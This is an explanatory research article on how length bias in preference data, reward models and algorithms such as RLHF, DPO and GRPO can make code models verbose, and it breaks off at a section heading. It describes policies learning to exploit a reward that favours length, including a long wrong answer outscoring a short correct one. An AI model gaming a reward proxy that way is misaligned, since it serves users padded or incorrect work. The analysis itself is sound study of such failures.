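# Length bias in reward models and preference data as a cause of verbose code

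## How preference training works and where length can enter

Length bias is a tendency to score a longer answer higher when it is no better than a shorter one. It matters because developers train language models partly on such scores. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If length by itself raises the score, training rewards the language model for writing more. Researchers have found this pattern in summaries and chat answers since the earliest uses of the method. It is less clear whether length bias also makes models write more code than a task needs, since the program is only one part of what a coding model writes.

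A small example task is to write a Python function that counts how often each word occurs in a text, ignoring case. Here is one solution.

```python
def word_counts(text):
    counts = {}
    for word in text.lower().split():
        if word in counts:
            counts[word] += 1
        else:
            counts[word] = 1
    return counts
```

And here is another.

```python
class WordCounter:
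    """Counts how often each word occurs in a text."""

    def __init__(self, text):
        # Check that the input is not None
        if text is None:
            raise ValueError("text must not be None")
        # Check that the input is a string
        if not isinstance(text, str):
            raise TypeError("text must be a string")
        # Store the text for later use
        self.text = text
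        # Create an empty dictionary for the counts
        self.counts = {}

    def count(self):
        # Convert the text to lower case and split it into words
        words = self.text.lower().split()
        # Go through the words one by one
        for word in words:
            # Check whether the word is already in the dictionary
            if word in self.counts:
                # Add one to the existing count
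                self.counts[word] += 1
            else:
                # Start a new count at one
                self.counts[word] = 1
        # Return the finished dictionary
        return self.counts


def word_counts(text):
    # Create a counter and return its result
    return WordCounter(text).count()
```

For any text, both functions return the same counts. Not counting blank lines, the second takes 30 lines and the first takes eight, and the extra lines add very little. Eleven of them are comments that restate the code beneath them. The class stores a text and a dictionary that nothing will use again. The check for `None` is redundant because `None` is not a string, so the next check would catch it. The short version also stops when given `None`, with Python's own error message. It could be cut to three lines by using a tool in Python's standard library.

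A programmer who had to maintain the code would probably choose the short version. A rater with forty more pairs to judge might choose the long one, because its documentation, input checks and structure make it look more professional. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, similarly explains that long answers in general are popular because they can seem more thorough and trustworthy to someone judging quickly. But Lambert is writing about chat, and programmers have reasons to dislike long code that don't apply to chat answers.

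### From a choice to a trained model

The rater's choice is stored as a preference pair, which consists of two answers to one prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. The pair doesn't include the rater's reason, so if the class version wins, the pair is equally consistent with a preference for comments, error checks, classes or simply longer answers.

From many such pairs developers fit a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The usual recipe rests on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

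P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, A has a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises this to about 73%, and a two-point lead to about 88%. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, because only the gap matters. Training the reward model minimises −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over all the pairs, which pushes the score of each chosen answer above that of its rejected partner. The model can lower this loss by using any feature that helps predict the choice, whether or not the rater cared about it. Length is such a feature when chosen answers tend to be longer, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), citing earlier work, reports that they do tend to be longer in preference data sets.

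*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a test set for reward models, gives an example in which a reward model scores three one-sentence explanations of Schrödinger's cat. The correct one, which says that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, scores 4.48. The same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition" is wrong and scores 4.47. The wrong sentence with an extra clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics scores 4.66. The error lowered the score by only 0.01, while the extra clause raised it by 0.19. Under the formula above, the long wrong answer has about a 54% chance of being preferred to the short correct one. This is a small advantage in a single hand-picked example, but training reinforces small advantages many times over.

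In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model, called the policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the goal as the expected reward minus β times the policy's divergence from the model it started as. The subtracted term is a penalty that keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are reliable. A standard reward model returns one score for the whole answer, so the score does not show whether comments, a class or a paragraph of explanation raised it.

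Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does not use a separate reward model. It keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but replaces the score r with β log(π(answer) / π_ref(answer)), where π is the probability that the policy gives to an answer and π_ref is the probability that the starting model gave to it. Training widens the gap in this score between the chosen and rejected answers. If the chosen answers tend to be needlessly long, the policy learns from that pattern directly.

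A third method removes human preference from the reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which *Tulu 3* (2024) named, a program checks the answer. The *Tulu 3* team gave ten points for a verifiably correct answer and none for anything else, on mathematics problems and on instructions precise enough for a program to check. For code, *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) explains, the check is typically a set of unit tests, which run the program on known inputs and compare the results. Both versions of `word_counts` pass the same tests and earn the same reward, so a plain pass/fail check favours neither, although some algorithms that spread the reward over tokens can still make length matter. The check also does not undo habits learned earlier. A policy that had already learned to write the class version would still earn the full reward for it, and the *Tulu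 3* team, which ran RLVR after preference training, penalised the policy for moving away from its starting point.

Developers also combine the methods. In *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model for code on pairs built from test results. The chosen program passed every test and the rejected one failed at least one, so no one's preference for comments affected the labels. Length bias could still enter if passing programs tended to be longer than failing ones. The code pairs in *RM-Bench* also match correct answers with incorrect ones, all written by one model. There, correct answers are only slightly longer, averaging 664 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) against 658 for incorrect ones. The gap may differ in other sets of problems.

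Rubrics, which list what a good answer should contain, can favour longer answers even when no human compares them. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes a training set-up in which criteria for the presence of something carried 90.2% of the weight. Answers that met more of these criteria were longer, while criteria for the absence of something showed no such relation to length. A code rubric with criteria for documentation and input validation would favour the class version of `word_counts` for the same reason, even if the rubric's author did not consider length.

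### Response length, reasoning length and code length

A coding model's output can grow in three places. Reasoning length counts the tokens that the model writes while thinking, before its answer begins. Response length counts everything in the visible answer, prose and code together. Code length counts the program itself, if possible with the comments apart. The `word_counts` task shows how far these can diverge, with lines standing in for tokens:

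| Answer | Reasoning length | Response length | Code length |
|---|---|---|---|
| The short function alone | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| The short function after 200 lines of thinking | 200 | 8 | 8 |
| The short function with 22 lines of explanation | 0 | 30 | 8 |
| The class version alone | 0 | 30 | 30, of which 12 are comments and description |

The last two answers have the same response length. If a study reported only total tokens, readers could not distinguish a model that writes concise code with a long explanation from one that writes verbose code with no explanation. Usage examples make counting harder because they are code but not part of the program.

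Another reason to treat reasoning length separately is that a rise in token count can reflect either useful work or padding. Lambert points out that reinforcement learning on checkable problems often makes models write more tokens per answer, and that this growth accompanies better results. Early RLHF also made answers longer, but with only marginal gains in preference rankings.

For *RM-Bench*, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o summarise its own detailed answers. Correct chat answers shrank from 351 tokens to 40, but correct code answers shrank only from 628 to 503, presumably because most of their tokens belonged to programs, which a summary can't leave out. If so, response length is a fairly good proxy for code length, at least for short exercises like these. But the summaries still removed a fifth of the tokens in the code answers, so prose alone can add substantially to a response's length.

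### When the longer answer is better

Some longer programs are better than shorter ones. The short `word_counts` splits the text at spaces, so it counts "cat" and "cat," as different words. A version that strips punctuation needs an extra line but suits most real texts better. The type check in the class version might be worth having in a library used by strangers, and a beginner might learn something from the comments. A rater who chooses the longer answer for reasons like these shows no bias. Verbose code therefore means only code that is longer than the task needs, with behaviour and clarity held equal. Equal behaviour is easy to test, but clarity depends on the reader, which is the main reason for counting comments separately from the rest of the code.

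A correlation between length and score is weak evidence of bias, because more helpful answers are often longer. A test for bias has to vary length while keeping true quality fixed. *Penalizing Length* (2025), a study of automatic scores for translations, defines the bias at length l as the average predicted quality of translations of that length minus their true quality. The scoring systems it studied were biased against longer translations. *One Bias After Another* (2026) applies the same idea to reward models, using school mathematics answers, which can be lengthened or shortened without becoming less correct. Its standard requires only that scores show no differences due to length when correctness is the same. An older reward model favoured wordy answers by this test, while some of the newest can overcorrect and penalise them.

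When researchers cannot rewrite the answers, they use a cruder measure of length bias. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) splits a set of answer pairs into those where the longer answer is better and those where the shorter answer is better, then subtracts a judge's accuracy on the second group from its accuracy on the first. A judge that is right 90% of the time when the longer answer is better and 60% of the time when the shorter answer is better has a length bias of 30 percentage points. The weakness of this measure is that the two groups may also differ in difficulty.

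A reward model can also make errors by ignoring legitimate length. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an experiment that tested two ways of weakening the link between length and reward. Both weakened the link, but both also made the reward model worse at predicting preferences overall, and its failure rate more than doubled on prompts where annotators favour the longer answer.

### Four links from length bias to verbose code

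For length bias to be a cause of verbose code, by the route that most people have in mind, four things have to be true:

1. Raters choose longer code over shorter code that does the same job as clearly.
2. Reward models fitted to their choices score longer code higher.
3. Training on those scores amplifies the preference, so that the policy writes more than it did before.
4. The growth falls in the program, and not only in the prose around it.

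Measuring what raters favour in code requires human comparisons of programs that pass the same tests and differ in little besides length. Votes on public chat sites are weaker evidence because the longer answer may also come from the stronger model, and researchers can adjust for that only statistically. Many raters are now automated judges, which are language models prompted to compare answers. Testing them on the same pairs costs far less than testing human raters.

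Reward models allow a cleaner test because they can score any text. Both versions of `word_counts` can be scored, first alone and then with the same sentence of explanation added to each, and the scores compared. *RM-Bench* similarly presents each correct and incorrect answer in concise, detailed and Markdown-formatted versions, and its hardest comparisons set a plain correct answer against a wrong one in a more elaborate style. Such tests also need to control for formatting and punctuation, because long answers often have more paragraph breaks, bold text and exclamation marks. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures length and each of these features as separate biases. A reward model trained mostly on chat pairs may also apply to code what it learned from prose, so evidence that programmers choose short code would not by itself show that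 reward models are free of length bias.

Only training runs can properly test whether training amplifies length bias. The experimenter trains two copies of one model, one on the ordinary reward and the other on a reward with the effect of length removed, and compares their outputs. A reward model's bias toward length may not appear in the policy at all if the penalty for diverging from the starting model is strong enough.

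Researchers can find where answers grow by counting program lines, comments and prose separately before and after preference training. They can also design the reward to exclude prose. Zhu and colleagues extract a single block of code from each answer, check its syntax, and pass only the code to the reward model. An answer with several blocks or broken syntax gets no reward. Extra prose therefore cannot raise the reward, and any length bias in the reward model can favor only longer programs and comments. Observing code models in everyday use can show that their programs run long, but it cannot separate the effect of preference training from the effects of the code in their pretraining data or the instructions from a tool's maker.

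## How training can turn a slight preference for length into long output

A rater who picks the longer of two equally good programs 52.5% of the time is close to indifferent, but a language model trained on a reward that reflects this preference can end up writing the longer program almost nine times in ten. The RLHF objective itself can cause this amplification, even if the reward model has learned the rater's preference perfectly.

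### The optimum of reward training

RLHF's penalty for leaving the starting model usually relies on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) over the answers that the policy writes. For a single prompt, the quantity to maximise is

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

where the sums run over every possible answer y and the probabilities π(y) must add up to one. The standard derivation, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out in an appendix, attaches a multiplier λ to that constraint and sets the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero:

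r(y) − β (log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for log π(y) gives log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β, plus a constant that is the same for every answer. Taking exponentials gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

The best policy is the starting model with each answer's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* calls this the "reward-tilted reference". A large β barely changes the starting model's probabilities, while a small β moves most of the probability to the highest-scoring answers.

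Suppose that the starting model is equally likely to write either version of `word_counts`, and that the reward model scores the class version 0.1 higher. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, raters would choose the class version 52.5% of the time, since sigmoid(0.1) = 0.525. With β = 0.05, the gap divided by β is 2, so the trained model's odds of writing the class version are exp(2), or about 7.4 to 1. That is 88% of the time. Training has in effect multiplied the gap by 20 before putting it through the same formula. Other values of β give very different results:

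| β | How often the trained model writes the class version |
|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% |
| 0.5 | 55.0% |
| 0.1 | 73.1% |
| 0.05 | 88.1% |
| 0.02 | 99.3% |
| No penalty | 100% |

The middle of this range is realistic. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), Park, Rafailov and colleagues trained models with β set to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) studied the same effect for preferences in general in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. If β is 1 and the starting model favours no answer, the trained model reproduces the raters' proportions. If β is below 1, it exaggerates them. At β = 0.1, an answer that more than 70% of raters prefer makes up more than 99% of the trained model's output. Without any penalty, the model always gives the majority's answer, even if the majority is only 51%. They call this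 extreme case preference collapse, because the minority's preference virtually disappears. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) reach a similar result in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. With weak regularisation, the output distribution that training aims for is itself concentrated, so a better optimiser would not restore variety.

These papers attribute much of the problem to the penalty, but *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure to maximising expected reward, which the penalty only opposes. That seems the better description of a bias in the reward, since the table shows the bias growing as the penalty weakens. The penalty does have the drawback of preserving the starting model's habits. If that model already writes classes for everything, the factor π_ref(y) preserves the habit.

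Xiao and colleagues propose a different penalty that makes the trained model match the proportions of raters' preferences. In their experiments on Llama-2-7B with β = 0.1, the versions trained with this penalty produced longer answers, averaging 207 to 256 tokens, compared with 131 for standard RLHF. This is probably because the penalty favors improbable answers, and each added token makes an answer less probable.

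### From two programs to every possible length

A model can write programs of any length, so a slight preference for length can have a larger effect. In the conversation data that Park and colleagues used, answers average about 78 tokens, with a standard deviation of about 74. A model with about a 1.3% chance of stopping after each token would produce roughly this distribution. Suppose that the starting model writes this way and that the reward rises by a fixed amount per token. Training then multiplies an answer's probability by a factor slightly above one for each extra token, which partly offsets the drop in probability caused by the chance of stopping.

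A small reward for length can make output much longer. With β = 0.1, a reward of 0.064 per 100 tokens would double the average length to about 156 tokens. Raters with that preference would choose an answer 100 tokens longer only 51.6% of the time. If they chose it 53.2% of the time, the average length at the optimum would have no limit, and only a cap on output would stop the growth.

People's preference for length surely levels off, because few want a tenth page as much as a second. Programs for one task also probably vary less in length than conversational answers, since a function can end once it does its task. That would leave less variation for the reward to amplify, so the same length bias should lengthen code less than chat. How much less depends on how often the starting model already writes long solutions.

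### What the calculation assumes

The formula describes an optimum that real training may not reach. Developers often stop early, which leaves the policy somewhere between its starting point and the optimum. Xiao and colleagues note that stopping early reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it.

The effect of β also depends on the scale of the reward. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so two developers with the same β can get very different amounts of amplification. A gap of 0.1 also may not reflect a true preference of 52.5%. Learned reward models are imperfect, and Xiao and colleagues concede that in practice β may correct their scale. If r(y)/β is closer to the raters' real preferences than r(y) is, dividing by β corrects the scores and exaggerates the preferences little.

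Equal starting probabilities are a generous assumption too. If the starting model writes the class version only 10% of the time, the same reward gap at β = 0.05 raises this to 45%. From 1% it rises to 7%. The imbalance is usually far worse between two exact texts, because a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each token has a probability of 0.9, an extra 100 tokens make a text about 38,000 times less likely, and a reward factor of 7.4 is too small to offset that. But there are also vastly more long programs than short ones, so the calculation makes most sense for kinds of program, such as all the versions with a class and all those without. If every program of a kind has the same reward, the formula applies to the kind's total probability.

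Competing rewards can cancel the effect or reverse it. If the reward model also gives 0.1 points for simplicity, the short function ties with the long one and training doesn't change their relative odds. If it deducts a full point for a bug, a long program with a bug scores 0.9 below a short correct one, and at β = 0.05 training divides the long program's odds relative to the short one by about 66 million. Training amplifies every difference in score, so it also strengthens a strong preference for correct code. Length decides the outcome mainly when answers would otherwise score nearly the same, as many correct programs for an easy task do.

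Training can also favor length over quality when the reward model's scores barely reflect quality. In the Schrödinger's cat example from *RM-Bench*, the long wrong answer scored 0.18 higher than the short correct one. If both answers were equally likely before training, a policy trained on those scores with β = 0.05 would give the wrong one 97% of the time.

Under a pass/fail reward, the exponential factors for the two versions of `word_counts` cancel, so the trained model writes them in the same ratio as before. At its optimum, RLVR with a KL penalty would therefore not change how verbose correct programs are. However, a real network may be unable to represent that optimum. In that case, according to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small β pushes the network towards a few valid outputs. The argument doesn't determine whether those outputs are long or short.

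### Why DPO can exploit length

DPO aims at the same optimum, so all of this applies to it as well, but its loss also treats length in a way of its own. DPO's score for an answer, known as its implicit reward, depends on the answer's log-probabilities under the policy and the starting model. Each of these is a sum over the tokens, so the implicit reward is also a sum:

implicit reward = β × Σ log(π(token) / π_ref(token))

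Suppose the short version of `word_counts` has 60 tokens, the class version has 240, and β is 0.1. If training raises the probability of every token by 1%, the implicit reward rises by 0.06 for the short version and by 0.24 for the class version, four times as much. When the chosen answer is the longer one, training can therefore widen the gap between the two rewards with only a slight change to each token's probability.

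Length also increases the effect of training on rejected answers. Lowering the probability of every token by 1% reduces an answer's total log-probability four times as much as it would for an answer a quarter as long. If chosen and rejected answers were equally long on average and alike in other ways, the upward and downward effects would tend to offset each other. The objective sums over tokens whatever the raters prefer, but whether chosen answers are longer depends on the data.

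In the data sets that researchers have measured, chosen answers are usually longer than rejected ones, though not by much. Park and colleagues give averages of 79.6 tokens for chosen answers and 75.7 for rejected ones in a set of conversations, and 37.9 and 35.2 in a set of summaries. *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the chosen answer was longer in 59.78% of pairs in an evaluation set drawn from OpenAssistant, a collection of rated conversations. Always guessing the longer answer would be right almost 60% of the time on those pairs, and the six reward models tested on them were right 56% to 64% of the time. Some of the longer answers were presumably better, so the 60% does not measure bias alone.

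In theory, DPO with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model reaches the same optimum as RLHF, and summing over tokens does not itself add length. With a limited set of pairs, the path that training takes matters more. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) claims to prove that DPO's optimisation process is sensitive to length and proposes a change to the objective. Park and colleagues' models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data, which the researchers attribute to extrapolation. The loss compares only the answers in the data set, so it does not directly control the implicit reward for answers much longer than any of them.

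They tested this by computing the implicit reward for two sets of answers. For the answers in the data set, it had little or no correlation with length. For the answers that the trained models wrote, length explained 30% to 46% of its variance. This fits their explanation, but part of the correlation is probably arithmetic. On average, a trained model gives the tokens it writes a higher probability than the starting model does. Each token therefore tends to add to the implicit reward, so longer answers tend to have higher totals. Any model that training had changed would show some correlation of this kind, even if it had not learned to favour length.

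Park and colleagues give clearer evidence that training doesn't have to produce long output. They found only a weak relationship between output length and distance from the starting model. Models trained with a length term in the objective moved further from the starting model than ordinary DPO models with answers of about the same length.

### How GRPO can lengthen answers without a preference for length

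Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) can make answers longer even when a program does all the scoring. Answers from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained with GRPO, grew steadily longer during training. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that a division in GRPO's formula may cause some of this growth, which many researchers took as a sign of better reasoning.

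For each problem, GRPO samples a group of answers and scores them. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token in the answer gets this advantage as its weight, and GRPO then divides the total for each answer by the number of tokens. Take a group of four answers, two of them right (reward 1) and two wrong (reward 0). The average is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation, so the advantages are +1 and −1. The last column gives the weights under the correction that Liu, Chen and colleagues propose, with 1,000 as the fixed divisor:

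| Answer | Advantage in GRPO | Weight per token in GRPO | Weight per token after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 100 tokens | +1 | +0.01 | +0.0005 |
| Right, 1,000 tokens | +1 | +0.001 | +0.0005 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −1 | −0.01 | −0.0005 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −1 | −0.001 | −0.0005 |

If one wrong answer is ten times as long as another, GRPO gives both the same total penalty, so each token in the long one gets a tenth as much and the long answer loses less probability. Training therefore favours longer answers among the wrong ones. It favours shorter answers among the right ones, because a right answer that is a tenth as long gets ten times the reward per token. The overall effect on length depends on which of these effects is stronger. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) explains that GRPO tends to shorten output when it trains on right answers alone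 and to lengthen it when it trains on wrong answers alone.

*RL in Name Only?* (2025) supports this with a simpler training method. A model trained on both right and wrong answers wrote longer output than one trained only on right answers. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026), wrong answers also tended to be longer than right ones when a small Qwen model was trained with GRPO. That comparison is weaker evidence, because a model may write more when a problem is too hard for it, whatever algorithm trained it.

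The corrected algorithm is called Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right". It removes the division by the standard deviation, which gave extra weight to very easy or very hard problems. It also divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed, instead of by answer length, so a token counts the same in a long answer as in a short one. The weights in the table are smaller, but that is only a difference in scale.

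Liu, Chen and colleagues compared the two algorithms by training a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and there was no KL penalty. Answers grew longer under both algorithms while the reward was rising, but only GRPO's answers kept growing after the improvement had slowed. Dr. GRPO maintained accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, and its wrong answers were substantially shorter. Since the corrected algorithm also produced some growth, the division can't explain all of the growth under GRPO.

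Later work has mostly accepted the diagnosis. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, treats Dr. GRPO as a standard repair, and the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) lists seven other methods that leave out the division by length. Papers agree less on how to weight tokens. DAPO, another variant of GRPO, divides by the total number of tokens in the group, which also gives every token equal weight. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* warns that the choice of divisor can affect training stability when answers vary a lot in length. The correction may also affect length more than ability. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* used the corrected version to repeat its comparison of right and wrong training answers, and the trends in performance stayed the same.

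The same flaw can affect ordinary RLHF. The formula for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older algorithm common in RLHF, doesn't divide by answer length. But Liu, Chen and colleagues checked five popular open-source implementations and found that all of them do. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where all stretches of text have the same length and the division is harmless. This makes it harder to attribute longer answers to the reward model in experiments that use such code, because the code would penalise long low-scoring answers too lightly per token even if the reward model had no length bias.

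### Where the extra tokens land

None of these mechanisms determines whether the added tokens become reasoning, prose or code. A small extension of the first example shows why. Suppose that the starting model answers the `word_counts` request with the short function alone 65% of the time, with the short function and an explanation 30% of the time, and with the class version 5% of the time. Let both longer answers score 0.1 above the shortest, with β at 0.05:

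| Answer | Before training | After training | After training, if the class earns another 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short function alone | 65% | 20% | 17% |
| Short function with an explanation | 30% | 69% | 57% |
| Class version | 5% | 11% | 26% |

Responses get much longer in both cases. In the first, most of the growth is prose, because the starting model was already more likely to write explanations than classes. In the second, a slight extra preference for professional-looking code makes the class version more than twice as common as in the first.

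A reward model that reads only the visible answer doesn't directly reward longer reasoning, even if it is biased toward length. But GRPO's division by length usually counts every token the model writes, so 500 extra tokens dilute the penalty on a failed answer equally whether they are reasoning, comments or unnecessary functions. The answers in the mathematics experiments contained working but no programs, so the results can't show how a coding model would split the extra length between reasoning and code.

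Even if most of the extra length went into reasoning, longer reasoning might lead to longer programs, for instance by turning up more special cases to handle. It might equally help a model find a simpler solution. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, a review of 628 studies of techniques for improving generated code, Kadam (2026) considers both RLHF's length bias and GRPO's division by response length plausible causes of verbosity. But the research on these two mechanisms did not examine code quality directly, and Kadam knows of no direct measurement of whether verbose reasoning produces verbose code.

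## What people choose when they compare answers and code

Programmers who compared pairs of answers to coding questions for NVIDIA preferred answers that were, on average, 19% longer than the ones they rejected. For general questions, the gap was 9%. If reward models learn this preference, training can amplify it. But these figures cover whole answers, including both prose and code. When 73 software experts compared code alone, their ratings on comments differed from one another about as much as random ratings would.

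### ChatGPT against Stack Overflow

An early study, *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023), is often cited as evidence that people are misled by long programming answers. Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues took 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, and compared the accepted human answers with those from the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They found incorrect information in 52% of ChatGPT's answers and judged 77% verbose. The error rate is for a model that developers have long since replaced, but how people chose between the answers is still of interest.

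Kabir and colleagues counted 77% of ChatGPT's answers as verbose, meaning that they contained redundant, irrelevant or unnecessary information. They labelled ChatGPT's answers sentence by sentence but did not label the human answers in this way, so there is no human figure to compare with the 77%. ChatGPT's answers were only about a quarter longer on average, at 266 tokens against 214 for the human answers. The human answers also varied far more in length, with a standard deviation of 246 tokens against 88, so the human answer was probably the longer one in many pairs.

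Most of the padding the researchers describe is prose. ChatGPT repeated information from the question, gave long definitions and added unnecessary closing remarks. The researchers judged 87% of its answers to how-to questions verbose, compared with 84% for conceptual questions and 60% for debugging questions. They attribute the first two figures to step-by-step descriptions and elaborate definitions. These findings do not measure the length of the programs.

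Kabir and colleagues asked 12 participants, 11 of them students, to compare ChatGPT and human answers to the same questions, presented in the same format. Each participant had 20 minutes for up to eight questions and completed about five. They preferred the human answer 65% of the time and ChatGPT's 35%. Of the ChatGPT answers they preferred, 77% were wrong.

That last figure sounds alarming, but ChatGPT had answered five of the eight questions incorrectly. Someone who picked answers without reading them would have ended up with a wrong one in about 63% of the cases where they picked ChatGPT. The sample is also tiny. The study collected 56 pairs of ratings, and 35% of those is about 20 choices, so the difference between 63% and 77% comes down to roughly three choices. (The published percentages don't quite fit together either: 34.82% of 56 is 19.5, while 77.27% matches 17 choices out of 22.)

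The participants' ratings suggest that they did not simply prefer longer answers. They rated the human answers as more concise than ChatGPT's (4.16 against 3.69 on a five-point scale), more correct and more useful, but about equally comprehensive. In interviews, ten of the 12 participants named correctness as a main reason for their choices, and eight named qualities such as conciseness or comprehensiveness. Seven said that length helped them recognise ChatGPT's answers, which the group identified correctly 81% of the time. Some participants' choices may therefore have reflected their opinion of ChatGPT itself.

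Participants in the study by Kabir and colleagues failed to spot incorrect answers 39% of the time, and seven of them blamed explanations that seemed logical, thorough and easy to read. Length could plausibly mislead raters in this way, since a fuller explanation can make a wrong program look right. But Kabir and colleagues do not report how often participants chose the longer answer, and they did not vary length while keeping correctness fixed. Their study supports the claim that a well-written explanation can hide incorrect code, but not the claim that programmers like long programs.

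### Preferred answers to coding questions are longer

Data collected for training reward models gives a much larger sample. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, released more than 40,000 comparisons, of which 8,857 concern code. Two different models wrote the answers in each pair, out of a pool of 17. Three to five people rated every pair, and those who rated code needed work experience in software engineering. The table gives the average length of the whole answer in characters:

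| Part of the data | Preferred answers | Rejected answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 2,285 | 1,914 | 19.4% |
| Science and mathematics | 1,785 | 1,614 | 10.6% |
| General | 1,803 | 1,659 | 8.7% |
| Languages other than English | 1,130 | 1,091 | 3.6% |

The gap for code is also wider than the gaps Park and colleagues measured, which were about 5% in conversations and about 8% in summaries. The code gap is 371 characters, roughly the length of a 60-word paragraph or nearly two copies of the short `word_counts` function.

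Answers vary so much in length that, despite this gap, people still preferred the shorter answer in many pairs. The gap is about 0.31 standard deviations for code and 0.11 for general questions. If lengths followed a normal distribution and the lengths of the two answers in a pair were unrelated, the preferred answer would be longer in about 59% of code pairs and 53% of general pairs. The true shares are probably somewhat higher, because two answers to the same question usually have related lengths.

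Haste does not seem to explain the gap. The guidelines required raters to score each answer on five scales and justify the helpfulness score in 50 to 250 words. The raters of code also agreed closely, with a weighted kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. Part of that agreement comes from how Wang and colleagues cleaned the data. They kept the three closest ratings of each pair and discarded pairs on which even those three differed widely.

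Wang and colleagues asked raters comparing code to consider whether it had enough comments and followed an established coding style. They also told raters that verbosity should usually have no direct effect on the ranking, but that they should slightly prefer the shorter of two answers that seemed tied. Raters who followed these instructions might often choose a longer answer because of its comments rather than its length.

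Such a rater would show no length bias, because the instructions defined the comments as part of quality. A reward model trained on the choices could still learn a length bias, because the preference pairs include neither the instructions nor the raters' reasons. Wang and colleagues then trained language models using reward models fitted to this data, and some of the language models wrote far longer answers.

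### Separating length from the author of the answer

Differences in the models' ability could also explain the 19% gap. The 17 models included one with two billion parameters and one with 340 billion, so the two answers in a pair could come from models of very different ability. If the more capable models also tended to write longer answers, the preferred answers would be longer on average even if no rater cared about length.

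Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, has the same problem. Its remedy is style control, a regression that estimates each model's strength and the effect of style together. With length as the only style term, the regression can take this form:

log-odds that A beats B = s(A) − s(B) + γ × (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

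Here s(A) and s(B) are the strengths of the two models, and γ is the length coefficient. The log-odds are the input to the sigmoid, so when γ is zero, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. Style control also includes terms for formatting such as headings, lists and bold text, each with its own coefficient. Without these terms, γ would partly measure the appeal of formatting.

Suppose that model A's answers have 300 tokens, model B's have 200, and voters choose A 60% of the time. The log-odds of choosing A are 0.41. The length term is γ times the difference in length divided by the total length, which is 100/500, or 0.2. If γ is 1, length accounts for 0.2 of the 0.41, about half of A's apparent advantage, and the rest corresponds to a win rate of 55%.

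No one could estimate γ from only those two models if their answers always had exactly those lengths. A's answers would always be longer, so the same votes would fit either a large γ with equally strong models or a γ of zero with unequally strong ones. The estimate has to come from variation in the length of each model's answers, which are longer than a rival's on some questions and shorter on others.

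That variation is not random. A model may write more on a question because it has found more of the answer, or because the question is hard and it is struggling to answer it. In the first case, γ includes some real quality and overstates the bias. In the second, it may understate the bias. The problem is worse for coding questions because they range from requests for one command to requests for a whole application. An answer that leaves out half of the application will be shorter and worse than a complete one.

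A single length term also cannot distinguish a preference for longer code from a preference for longer prose. A version for coding questions would need separate terms for lines of code, lines of comments and words of explanation. If only the coefficient for words of explanation were large, voters would be rewarding explanation, and a model could satisfy them without writing longer programs.

### What experts prefer when they see only code

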